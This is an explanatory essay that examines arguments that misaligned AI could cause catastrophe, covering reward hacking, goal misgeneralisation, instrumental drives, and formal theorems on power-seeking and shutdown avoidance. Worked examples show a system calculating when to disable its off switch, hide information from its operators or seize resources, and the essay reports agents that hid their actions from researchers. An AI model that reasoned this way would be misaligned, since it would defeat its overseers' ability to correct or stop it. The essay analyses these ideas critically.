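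Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed reward functions in four simulated settings. In one setting, cars from a slip road had to join a motorway, and an AI controlled some of the cars. The researchers wanted a short average journey time, but they rewarded a high average speed. They trained neural networks of different sizes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the slip road and leave it there, which raised the average speed by keeping the motorway traffic moving fast.

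Suppose a system is rewarded for the average speed of 20 cars. If merging slows them all to 50 miles an hour, the average is 50. If one car stays stopped while the other 19 go 60, the average is 57, so the system earns a higher reward even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to bad results by the researchers' true standard, and in four of these the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the change. The other four rewards did little harm. In an aeroplane game, for example, larger networks still scored more points when rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible.

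A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent could have learned either goal in training, because going right and going for the coin had earned the same reward.

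A similar agent in *CoinRun* (2023) still got the coin in 59 per cent of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, so most of these successes were probably accidental.

The problem was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to be able to find it anywhere.

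But developers can only make this kind of fix if they know which two goals the training has failed to separate. Suppose they want a system to help people, and it instead learns to get high marks from the people who grade its answers. To separate these goals, the developers need examples in which the helpful answer gets a low mark or the unhelpful one a high mark. Those are the examples that the graders marked wrongly, and the graders may not know which ones they are.

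Later training may not remove a goal that a system has already learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in a maze. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different target. The researchers offered the agents pairs of objects, including colours and shapes they had never seen. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the preferred one in about 90 per cent of new pairs. Preferences from the first round often survived the second, even when the second no longer rewarded them.

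A system could acquire a crude goal before it can understand a better one. Language models have an advantage because they learn what people mean by "harm" or "honesty" before developers begin to reward particular behaviour, so developers don't have to teach these concepts from scratch. They still have to get the system to care about them.

### Whether training can set goals reliably

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think current training can't reliably give an AI the right goals. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and don't get the goals they train for. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and predicts human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's methods.

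AI training is often compared to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. Most people care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible, and many use contraception. The argument is that if such a long selection process produced creatures with other goals, training may do so too.

The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for a result needn't produce an agent that wants it. But developers, unlike evolution, can examine a system, notice a mistake and try again. The CoinRun experiments don't show that wrong goals will persist either, since a small change to the training levels mostly solved the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that such corrections will fail for a superintelligence. The corrections might fail if the system hid its real goals during testing, but that assumes it already has the wrong ones.

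Thorstad objects that ordinary misalignment is very far from catastrophic misalignment. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it would not put anyone in danger. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about humanity losing control of its future, or care about something else so much that it outweighed the loss.

The known cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal have been far less serious than human extinction. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that was supposed to open chests collected keys and ignored the chests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the usual result of a flawed reward as "benign but unintended behavior".

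Thorstad also argues that language models understand unstated limits. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad expects systems to misgeneralise less as they become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

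GPT-4o's answer is good evidence against Russell's literal-minded machine, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do in pursuit of a goal. Thorstad described the terrible plan himself, so the model only had to reject it. A harder test would give a model a difficult task, powerful tools and plenty of time, and see whether it chose an acceptable plan without being asked about ethics. Developers also reward models for giving decent answers, so a model that cared about people and one that cared only about approval would probably both have refused. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had conspired to hide their actions from researchers, which is some reason to doubt that good answers guarantee good behaviour.

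The mildness of past failures also offers limited reassurance, because the systems could do so little. The tomato agent, for example, could do nothing worse than put a bucket on its head. Still, Thorstad is right that a more powerful system wouldn't necessarily have a worse goal, and people who expect a catastrophe need to explain why it would.

How bad a goal has to be to cause extinction depends partly on whether the system can ever have enough of what it wants. Suppose a machine values each human life as highly as a million paperclips. It would then value all 8 billion people as highly as 8 × 10¹⁵ paperclips. The Earth contains enough iron for about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, over a hundred billion times as many, so the machine would accept everyone's death in exchange for the iron. But if it had no use for more than a billion paperclips, the most it could gain would be worth a thousand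 lives to it, and killing everyone would never be worthwhile.

Human values often restrain each other in a similar way. As Heylighen points out, a plan that is extreme by one standard usually conflicts with others. A language model that kept this mixture of values would be less likely to accept a catastrophe for the sake of its task. But training that rewarded only finished tasks could weaken the mixture, because the model would lose reward whenever one of its values stopped it from finishing.

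## How an ordinary task leads to survival, resources and control as subgoals

Step 3 of the extinction argument is the claim that a system with the wrong goal would pursue that goal by harmful means, because survival, resources and control would help it with almost any goal. Without this step, the system could have the wrong goal and still be harmless. The best-known early argument for this claim is about a robot that plays chess.

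### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, describes a robot that cares only about chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines. Nobody has to program either behaviour. Omohundro compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

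Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects them in any sufficiently powerful AI unless its designers counteract them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists his drives as self-improvement, rationality, preserving one's goals, preventing "counterfeit utility", self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Counterfeit utility is a score that rises without the thing it is supposed to measure. For example, the robot could just write a bigger number in its win counter if its goal were to raise that number, but this wouldn't help if its goal were to win actual games.

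The drive towards rationality arises because inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off. Omohundro thinks a system that can rewrite its own code would remove such inconsistencies, if doing so didn't take too many resources.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves and positions it searches. This is right about ordinary chess programs. Deep Blue chose among legal moves, and no legal move disables a power switch. But an agent that can send emails, run commands and predict what people will do can also choose to protect itself. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on the range of actions a system can consider as well as on its skill at the task.

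### Bostrom's five subgoals

Bostrom's 2012 paper builds on Omohundro's and discusses exceptions at greater length. The first subgoal it discusses is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. But it needn't value survival for its own sake, and might give it up. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case with two AIs that share a goal, where the weaker one destroys itself so that the stronger can control everything. A program that can copy itself also has little reason to protect any particular copy.

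An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged. In Omohundro's example, a book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would work against what it now values. Bostrom considers keeping the same goals more fundamental than survival for software, because a copy with those goals can carry on the work. The exceptions mostly involve other agents. For example, a trading partner that can inspect an AI's goals might refuse to deal with one that would break a promise whenever that served its other goals. The AI might then do better by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting the partner check. People sometimes change their goals knowingly too, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

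Cognitive enhancement, Bostrom's third subgoal, helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions, but it isn't always worthwhile. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need to become an expert. Bostrom also doubts that agents will bother to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs, since inconsistencies that a clever bookmaker could exploit do little harm to someone who never meets one.

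Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. But new tools take time to develop and learn, and whether they help depends on the agent's goals. Mechanical looms made cloth more cheaply, yet handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them. Even an AI that ruled the world might avoid a technology that would make rebellion easier.

The last subgoal is acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that a system with no rivals would still seek more after it had enough computers to run on. Even if it cared only about one planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to build computers to plan for that planet and defences to guard it. If it had spacecraft that could copy themselves, it would need to launch only one to start collecting. An agent without such technology might find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of getting them, and one that started late might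 find that its rivals had taken everything.

Bostrom argues that many agents, though not necessarily all, are likely to have these subgoals. We also can't predict how a system will try to get resources just from knowing that this is one of its subgoals, especially if it can find methods that we can't.

### Hinton on control

Hinton reaches a similar conclusion with less theory. According to Brown, Hinton points out that people have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI systems don't. He worries about letting these systems create their own subgoals, but developers have an obvious reason to allow it, because someone who asks an agent to organise a conference doesn't want to explain that it will need a venue.

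The agent could organise the conference more easily if it could read the organiser's email, use the company credit card and sign contracts. The same access would help just as much with opening a shop or moving an office, so an agent that did many different jobs could learn to seek wider access at the start of each. Control, in Hinton's sense, is close to what researchers call power, an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

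Ma reports that Hinton said in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people out of the way only when its mission required it, but that a system much smarter than us would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Seeking control can also backfire. If an agent asks for the company credit card on its first day, people may not trust it with anything else. A simple calculation can show how whether control is worth seeking depends on what the agent must give up or risk to get it.

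### When a system would resist

Suppose a system picks whichever action gives it the best chance of finishing its task. It is certain to finish unless someone switches it off first, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will. It can disable the switch, but the effort brings a 1 per cent chance that it fails at the task. The system will disable the switch, because doing so raises its chance of finishing from 95 to 99 per cent.

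The system would make the same choice whether its task was curing malaria or sorting stamps, and it needs no fear of death to make it. It disables the switch because a 5 per cent chance of being switched off reduces its expected success more than the 1 per cent loss from disabling the switch. If the chance of a switch-off were only half a per cent, it would leave the switch alone.

Other values can change the answer:

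| What the system cares about | Leaves the switch | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 0.95 | **0.99** |
| The task, but disabling the switch counts as a loss of 0.1 | **0.95** | 0.89 |
| The task and avoiding injuries, where disabling the switch has a 2 per cent chance of causing an injury that counts as a loss of 10 | **0.95** | 0.79 |
| The same, but with a harmless way to disable the switch | 0.95 | **0.99** |
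| The task, but in 5 per cent of cases finishing would be as bad as success is good, and people switch it off only in those cases | **0.95** | 0.89 |

In the second row, any loss above 0.04 would stop the system from disabling the switch, so even a mild preference for obedience is enough. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 50 per cent, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.5, and the system would disable it despite the loss of 0.1. A fixed preference for obedience would therefore fail when people were most likely to use the switch, perhaps because they had noticed something wrong.

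A system that always obeys an order to stop could still hide information that would lead its operators to give that order, unless it also treats preventing the order as disobedience.

A dislike of harm has a similar gap, as the fourth row shows. Clark argues that a system that truly cared about human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but might still have a reason to keep people from overruling it. It could do this without hurting anyone, by persuading them or making the switch awkward to use. Even if it did hurt the people in charge, the harm would fall on a tiny part of the population. Suppose 80 people control the switch and the system adds up the welfare of 8 billion. Ruining the lives of all 80 would reduce the total by about one part in a hundred million, and even a slightly better chance of success could outweigh that loss.

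In the last row, which is more hopeful, the system accepts that it may be wrong about what people want and treats being switched off as a useful correction. Clark agrees that such a system would prefer to defer to people, provided it estimated its own uncertainty well and people used the switch sensibly. If they switched it off at random, it would learn nothing from the decision and would again have a reason to resist.

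### Why a modest task may not help

Bostrom argues that an AI could have a reason to keep acting even after completing a small task that needs few materials. In his example, an AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, a reasonable AI would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it would do better to count them again than to do nothing.

Suppose the system estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that it has made a mistake. If a recount finds and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, and a second recount lowers it to 1 in a million. Each recount gains a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. If the system has nothing else to do and its goal doesn't penalize effort, it will keep counting.

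Counting paperclips forever is harmless in itself, but the system could also calculate that its cameras or memory might be faulty. Better sensors, more computers and a fence around the warehouse would each make it slightly more certain of the count. If its goal set no limit on certainty, it could use as many resources as a system whose goal was to make endless paperclips.

The argument depends heavily on the system losing nothing by making extra effort. Suppose each recount instead subtracts one millionth of the value of the whole task. The first recount gains 90 millionths and the second 9, but the third would gain only 0.9, so the system stops after two. Bostrom allows for this in a footnote about an even smaller task, making 32 paperclips, where he describes unlimited resource acquisition only "if there were no relevant cost to the agent".

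People usually stop much earlier, when a result is good enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* cites Herbert Simon's work on this and argues that a sensibly designed machine would do the same. A system that needed to be only 99.9 per cent sure would have no reason to recount after reaching that level. But a threshold doesn't determine which plan the system uses to reach it. Buying wire from a shop and seizing a steelworks might both give a 99.9 per cent chance of success. A system whose only goal was to pass the threshold would have no preference between them, so its designers would still need to give it a reason to choose the shop.

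### The Riemann hypothesis

In another of Bostrom's examples, people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The idea probably came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*. Nobody knows in advance how much computing the task will take, even though it seems modest because it ends with a single answer. More computers could therefore always improve the chance of finding that answer.

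The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis in this example with Claude, and the destruction the example describes did not occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that several checking programs have confirmed it.

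In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a related result. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check its findings. We would want a system that runs out of ideas to behave this way, and Bostrom's AI behaves quite differently.

In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) finds this encouraging, arguing that Claude is now a superhuman mathematician that people can leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Claude could have given up and called the problem too hard, or broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Instead, Alpöge quietly released a PDF on a Friday.

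The proof refutes the prediction that any AI able to settle the Riemann hypothesis would try to take over the world's computers to do it, but Bostrom didn't predict that. He described an AI that cares only about the answer and has the power to take whatever it needs. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), Claude worked under a mathematician's patient prompting. Alpöge says he guided the work to a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

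Even a ruthless AI might have behaved just as well in Claude's position. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of finding the proof on the computers it already had, and a 90 per cent chance if it secretly seized more and wasn't caught. If people had an 80 per cent chance of catching it and ending the project, seizing more computers would reduce its chance of finding the proof to 18 per cent. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of catching it, seizing them would raise its chance to 81 per cent. Good behaviour by a system that would probably be caught misbehaving is therefore weak evidence of how a system that could probably avoid detection would behave.

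It is still some evidence, because an AI with Bostrom's single-minded goal might have tried something smaller, such as taking computing time from another project, and there is no report that Claude did. But a commenter on Snider's post suspects that today's sort of alignment will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to get around it. The proof can't show whether that is right, because Claude had no such reason.

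People also handled the remaining doubt differently from Bostrom's paperclip-counting AI. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The AI would keep working forever to rule out such a small possibility, but mathematicians had more useful work to do than build more checkers.

### Whether a machine would want to dominate

In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, Pinker raises a more basic objection, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that tyrants want to dominate because of how natural selection shaped human brains, and a machine has no such history. He thinks an AI could just as well solve problems without wanting to rule anyone.

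He is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a taste for power. Bostrom agrees, and his own orthogonality thesis is similar. But in the argument, an AI seeks control only as a means. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, as Bostrom points out, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans. Similarly, a surgeon can lock the operating theatre door without wanting to dominate the people outside.

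Pinker's objection does remove one reason for a machine to seek control. A tyrant may cling to power after it stops doing him any good, but a machine that wanted control only as a means would give it up at that point, and would never seize it if asking worked better. Anyone who expects a takeover therefore has to show that control would be worth the effort, not just point to how ambitious people behave.

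Machines could also learn to seek control for its own sake, without having evolved to do so. If training rewards finished tasks, and agents with more control finish more of them, training may strengthen the habit of seeking control, even in situations where control doesn't help. Natural selection gave people a liking for sugar in much the same way, and they still eat it when they have plenty of food.

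### Deadlines, side effects and cheaper cooperation

Short tasks leave less time to benefit from subgoals. Suppose a system could double its speed by spending a day seizing a data centre. For a six-hour task, this would waste time. For a ten-day task, it would save four days, because the system would spend one day on the seizure and five on the work. The break-even point is a two-day task.

A short deadline also makes it less likely that the system will be switched off before it finishes its task. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off during a month, the chance on any one day is about 0.17 per cent. A system with only today's work to finish therefore wouldn't try to prevent a switch-off if trying carried a 1 per cent risk of failing the task. But many of the most valuable tasks, such as developing a drug or running a company, take years.

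Making a system care much less about the distant future is not as safe as giving it a deadline, because the system could still plan to expand. Bostrom points out that it would care less about distant drawbacks as well as distant benefits. If launching another spacecraft in 100 million years would be worthwhile at the time, the system would discount the drawbacks and benefits equally, so it would still plan to launch.

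Designers could also penalise side effects, so that a system preferred plans that left the world mostly unchanged. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. For this to work, the system would have to be motivated to follow the second half of the instruction, as well as understand it.

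A penalty based on physical change would do little to stop a system from disabling a switch, because that may require cutting only one wire. The designers would have to penalise any loss of people's ability to intervene, which is harder to measure than energy or matter. The penalty would also have to cover what the system got others to do. Omohundro warns that a system averse to changing its own code might build another system to do the work for it.

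An AI can often get what it needs more easily by cooperating than by fighting. A system that needs computers can rent them, and one that depends on human engineers for electricity would be foolish to attack them. A system with rivals of similar ability might also gain more by trading with them than by fighting them. Bostrom accepts that cooperation could be the best way for an AI to reach its goal, but warns that its behaviour could change suddenly if its situation did. If an AI cooperates only because doing so serves its goal, people are safe only while that remains true.

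Clark says a system could respond to people who are able to stop it by removing them, complying with them, influencing them or making itself indispensable. It would choose whichever took the least effort. A hospital might come to rely so heavily on an AI for its prescriptions that nobody would dare to switch it off. The system would then be protected from shutdown just by doing its job well, and the hospital couldn't tell from this whether the system had been aiming for that protection.

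## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Some researchers have tried to prove step 3 instead of relying on examples such as the chess robot. Their proofs start from a simple count. Suppose a machine will end up permanently in one of four states. One is the off state, and the machine can reach the other three only by staying on. If the four states receive random rewards, with no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for three quarters of the possible reward functions. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be best for 99 per cent of the possible reward functions.

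The count doesn't depend on the machine wanting to survive. It treats every way of assigning rewards as equally likely, and critics doubt that a result based on this assumption is much evidence about a trained machine.

### A formal definition of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea using Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts to earn rewards. The model has a finite set of states, *S*, and a finite set of actions, *A*. At each step the agent is in one state and chooses an action. A transition function, *T*, gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each state. The discount rate, γ, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of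 its value.

The main example in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can switch itself off or enter one of two rooms, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, an upper spot and a lower spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay only at the lower spot, because it must move back down after one step at the upper spot.

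Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from where it is:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*(*R*, *s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V* is the largest discounted total that an agent in state *s* could expect to collect if *R* were its reward function. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the result to the size of a single reward. When γ is 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every future step adds up to 9, and the factor reduces that to 1. The average can cover any range of reward functions. In the table below, each state has a random reward between 0 and 1.

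| State | What the agent can do there | POWER | POWER when γ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | Stay, or visit the upper spot every other step | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Lower right | Stay, or move to the upper spot for good | 2/3 | 0.67 |

Each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the off state gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. An agent at the lower right can choose the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average.

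### The theorems

One of the theorems proves that states with more options tend to have more power. Let *F*(*s*) be the set of futures open to an agent in state *s*, where each future is a record of how often the agent visits each state. *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every future in *F*(*s*′) into one in *F*(*s*). In that case:

POWER(*s*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(*s*′, γ)

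"Most" has a special meaning here. Any reward function's numbers can be shuffled among the states, in up to 40,320 ways in the two-room example. The inequality means that at least as many of these shuffles give *s* more power than *s*′ as give *s*′ more power than *s*.

The proof pairs shuffles of the rewards. If the two left-hand spots have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the lower left has more power than the lower right. Swapping the left-hand rewards with the right-hand ones reverses this. Every shuffle that favours the left has a partner that favours the right, but some that favour the right have no partner, because the right-hand room has a second place to stay.

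The other theorem is about actions. Let *P*(*s*, *a*, γ) be the probability that action *a* is optimal in state *s*. If the futures that follow *a* contain a copy of those that follow *a*′, and the agent has no other way into either set of states, then:

*P*(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ *P*(*s*, *a*′, γ)

So going right tends to be optimal at least as often as going left, whatever the value of γ.

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use another theorem, about agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, which corresponds to a γ of 1. Such agents tend not to finish in any one end state when they could reach several others. With random rewards between 0 and 1, going right is best for about 47 per cent of reward functions, going left for 29 per cent and switching off for 24 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where an agent that dies at once reaches a single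 end state, while one that stays alive can still reach thousands.

An impatient agent may have no tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose γ is only 1/2, and four of the eight states, chosen at random, have a reward of 1 while the others have 0. Switching off is then optimal for 50 per cent of the arrangements and going right for only 46 per cent, with both optimal for some arrangements. This is because the agent gets the off state's reward immediately but has to pass through an entrance to reach the spots in a room.

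Turner and colleagues also show that the action that gives an agent more power isn't always the better one. Suppose a long road leads to three end states and a shortcut leads to only two of them. The long road gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better choice only when the end state the shortcut doesn't reach is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally. Under their formal definition of power, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one of the available choices is the winning number. A later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli, which Clark summarises, covers many agents that don't act optimally, but it still relies on counting goals in much the same way.

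### From useful to catastrophic

A goal can be easier to achieve with more power without the agent going after that power, let alone at any price. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

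Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, very few will rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the extinction argument needs a superintelligence to do something comparable to trying to rule the world, while the usual evidence supports only behavior comparable to wanting money or robbing a bank.

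Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim that power would help depends on what counts as promoting a goal.

### Shutdown and human disempowerment

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they suggest agents will avoid shutdown but don't show that a system would try to take over. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to take over. Turner and colleagues also suggest that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture.

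Thorstad is right about that gap. Someone could try to fill it by adding an action to the model, such as seizing the world's power stations, and assuming that it leads to more end states than leaving the stations alone. The theorem would then favour the seizure, but only because of the modeller's assumption. In the real world, a takeover could also close off options, since a machine can't trade with people it has killed or learn anything more from them.

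Still, avoiding shutdown matters to the extinction argument in its own right, because survival is one of the subgoals in step 3 and a machine that resists shutdown has a reason to act against the people who can turn it off. The theorems don't establish whether it would do so by hiding a mistake or by killing someone.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment in which he replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world offers three end states, an agent with random rewards will go to Dreamland 97 per cent of the time.

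He thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states is not a good way to predict what they would do.

This is a fair criticism of the count. The proportion of reward functions that favour staying on depends on how finely the modeller divides up each part of the world, and the theorems don't determine the right division. A modeller could even get Dreamland's result without building anything, by treating every arrangement of dust on a switched-off computer as a separate end state.

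It is less convincing as a reply to the broader argument. Most tasks that people would give a machine are about the outside world. If the task is to cure malaria, no state in Dreamland contains a cure, so all 97 must share one reward. They then count as one state, and the proportion that favours staying outside returns to three quarters. The outside states must also differ in ways that affect the reward, but for most useful tasks they do. In the malaria example, only some of them contain a cure.

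Dreamland would also be hard to build. It would run on a computer, and a system that wanted to stay there might try to stop people from unplugging the computer. The model avoids this problem only by assuming that nothing can ever disturb Dreamland.

### Most reward functions and trained agents

The strongest objection is that we can infer little about any particular agent from facts about shuffled rewards. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is the best choice in only a quarter of the ways to shuffle those numbers. A crime is best in the other three quarters, the same proportion as in the count that began with an off state. Yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad is probably a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random shuffle.

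Turner and colleagues largely accept this. They note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring the mathematics closer to how agents are trained, and Thorstad (2026) sets out their result in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that training makes an agent behave well in every state it visits but puts no limit on the rewards it learns for other states. The agent then meets a new situation, in which it can shut down or move to one of several unfamiliar states. Some reward functions make shutting down the best choice. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the reward for the off state with the reward for a state it can keep returning to gives another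 function, under which shutting down is no longer best. Both functions fit the training equally well. With nine such states, at most about one in ten of the possible reward functions would favour shutting down.

This assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn every reward function that fits its training, which Thorstad finds implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Today's models also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

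The CoinRun experiments support Thorstad on this point, because the agent learned to run right instead of picking up a random goal. But running right was still the wrong goal, and training could favour control more often than chance would. The count could therefore overstate or understate the danger, and we would have to look at the training to know which.

### Power in any decision

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a more general result. He replaces the sequence of rewards with a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events leading to possible outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be, and chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility. Its power is the range of lotteries (sets of probabilities for the outcomes) it can bring about.

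Tarsney then considers a "random agent", whose utilities favour no outcome in advance. Suppose it chooses between two menus, one with tea and coffee and the other with tea, coffee and juice. It prefers the longer menu if it likes juice best, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it doesn't care and picks a menu at random, so it picks the longer menu two thirds of the time overall. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one position over another whenever the first offers every lottery that the second does and at least one more.

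Any agent that cares about the outcome would want some gains in power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can choose one to have a 50 per cent chance, with the other two equally likely. In a second position, it could raise the chance of its chosen outcome to 90 per cent. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will prefer the second position, and may take a risk to reach it. An agent that values only one outcome would accept up to a 44 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. Money, energy and computing power may be useful in roughly this way, because they help with almost any project.

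Real choices are rarely so clear, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it give one outcome of its choice a 25 per cent chance and leaves the other nine with about 8 per cent each.

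An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will take the first option, which guarantees it a good outcome, but an agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes will take the second, which raises its chance of success from 11 to 25 per cent. We therefore can't tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goal.

This problem largely disappears when an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes would now accept up to a 75 per cent risk of complete failure for a chance at absolute power, because its best alternative is a 25 per cent chance of success. But the agent that is easy to please would accept no risk, since it can already be certain of a good outcome. Tarsney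 makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, or who would lose a lot by seeking power.

That makes the result more relevant to superintelligence than to today's systems. An office assistant has no realistic way to take over the world, so its choices are mostly between positions that nobody can rank by power. A system that far exceeded people in every relevant skill might have a real chance of near-absolute power, and then even a rough idea of its goal could be enough to predict that it would seek that power. Its earlier behaviour would be a poor guide, because it would never have had such a choice. If many systems had similar strength, however, perhaps none would ever get that chance.

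Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. He also points out that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### What random desires would favour

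In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gets weaker results from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. If Sia only ever makes one choice, between two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one would destroy her.

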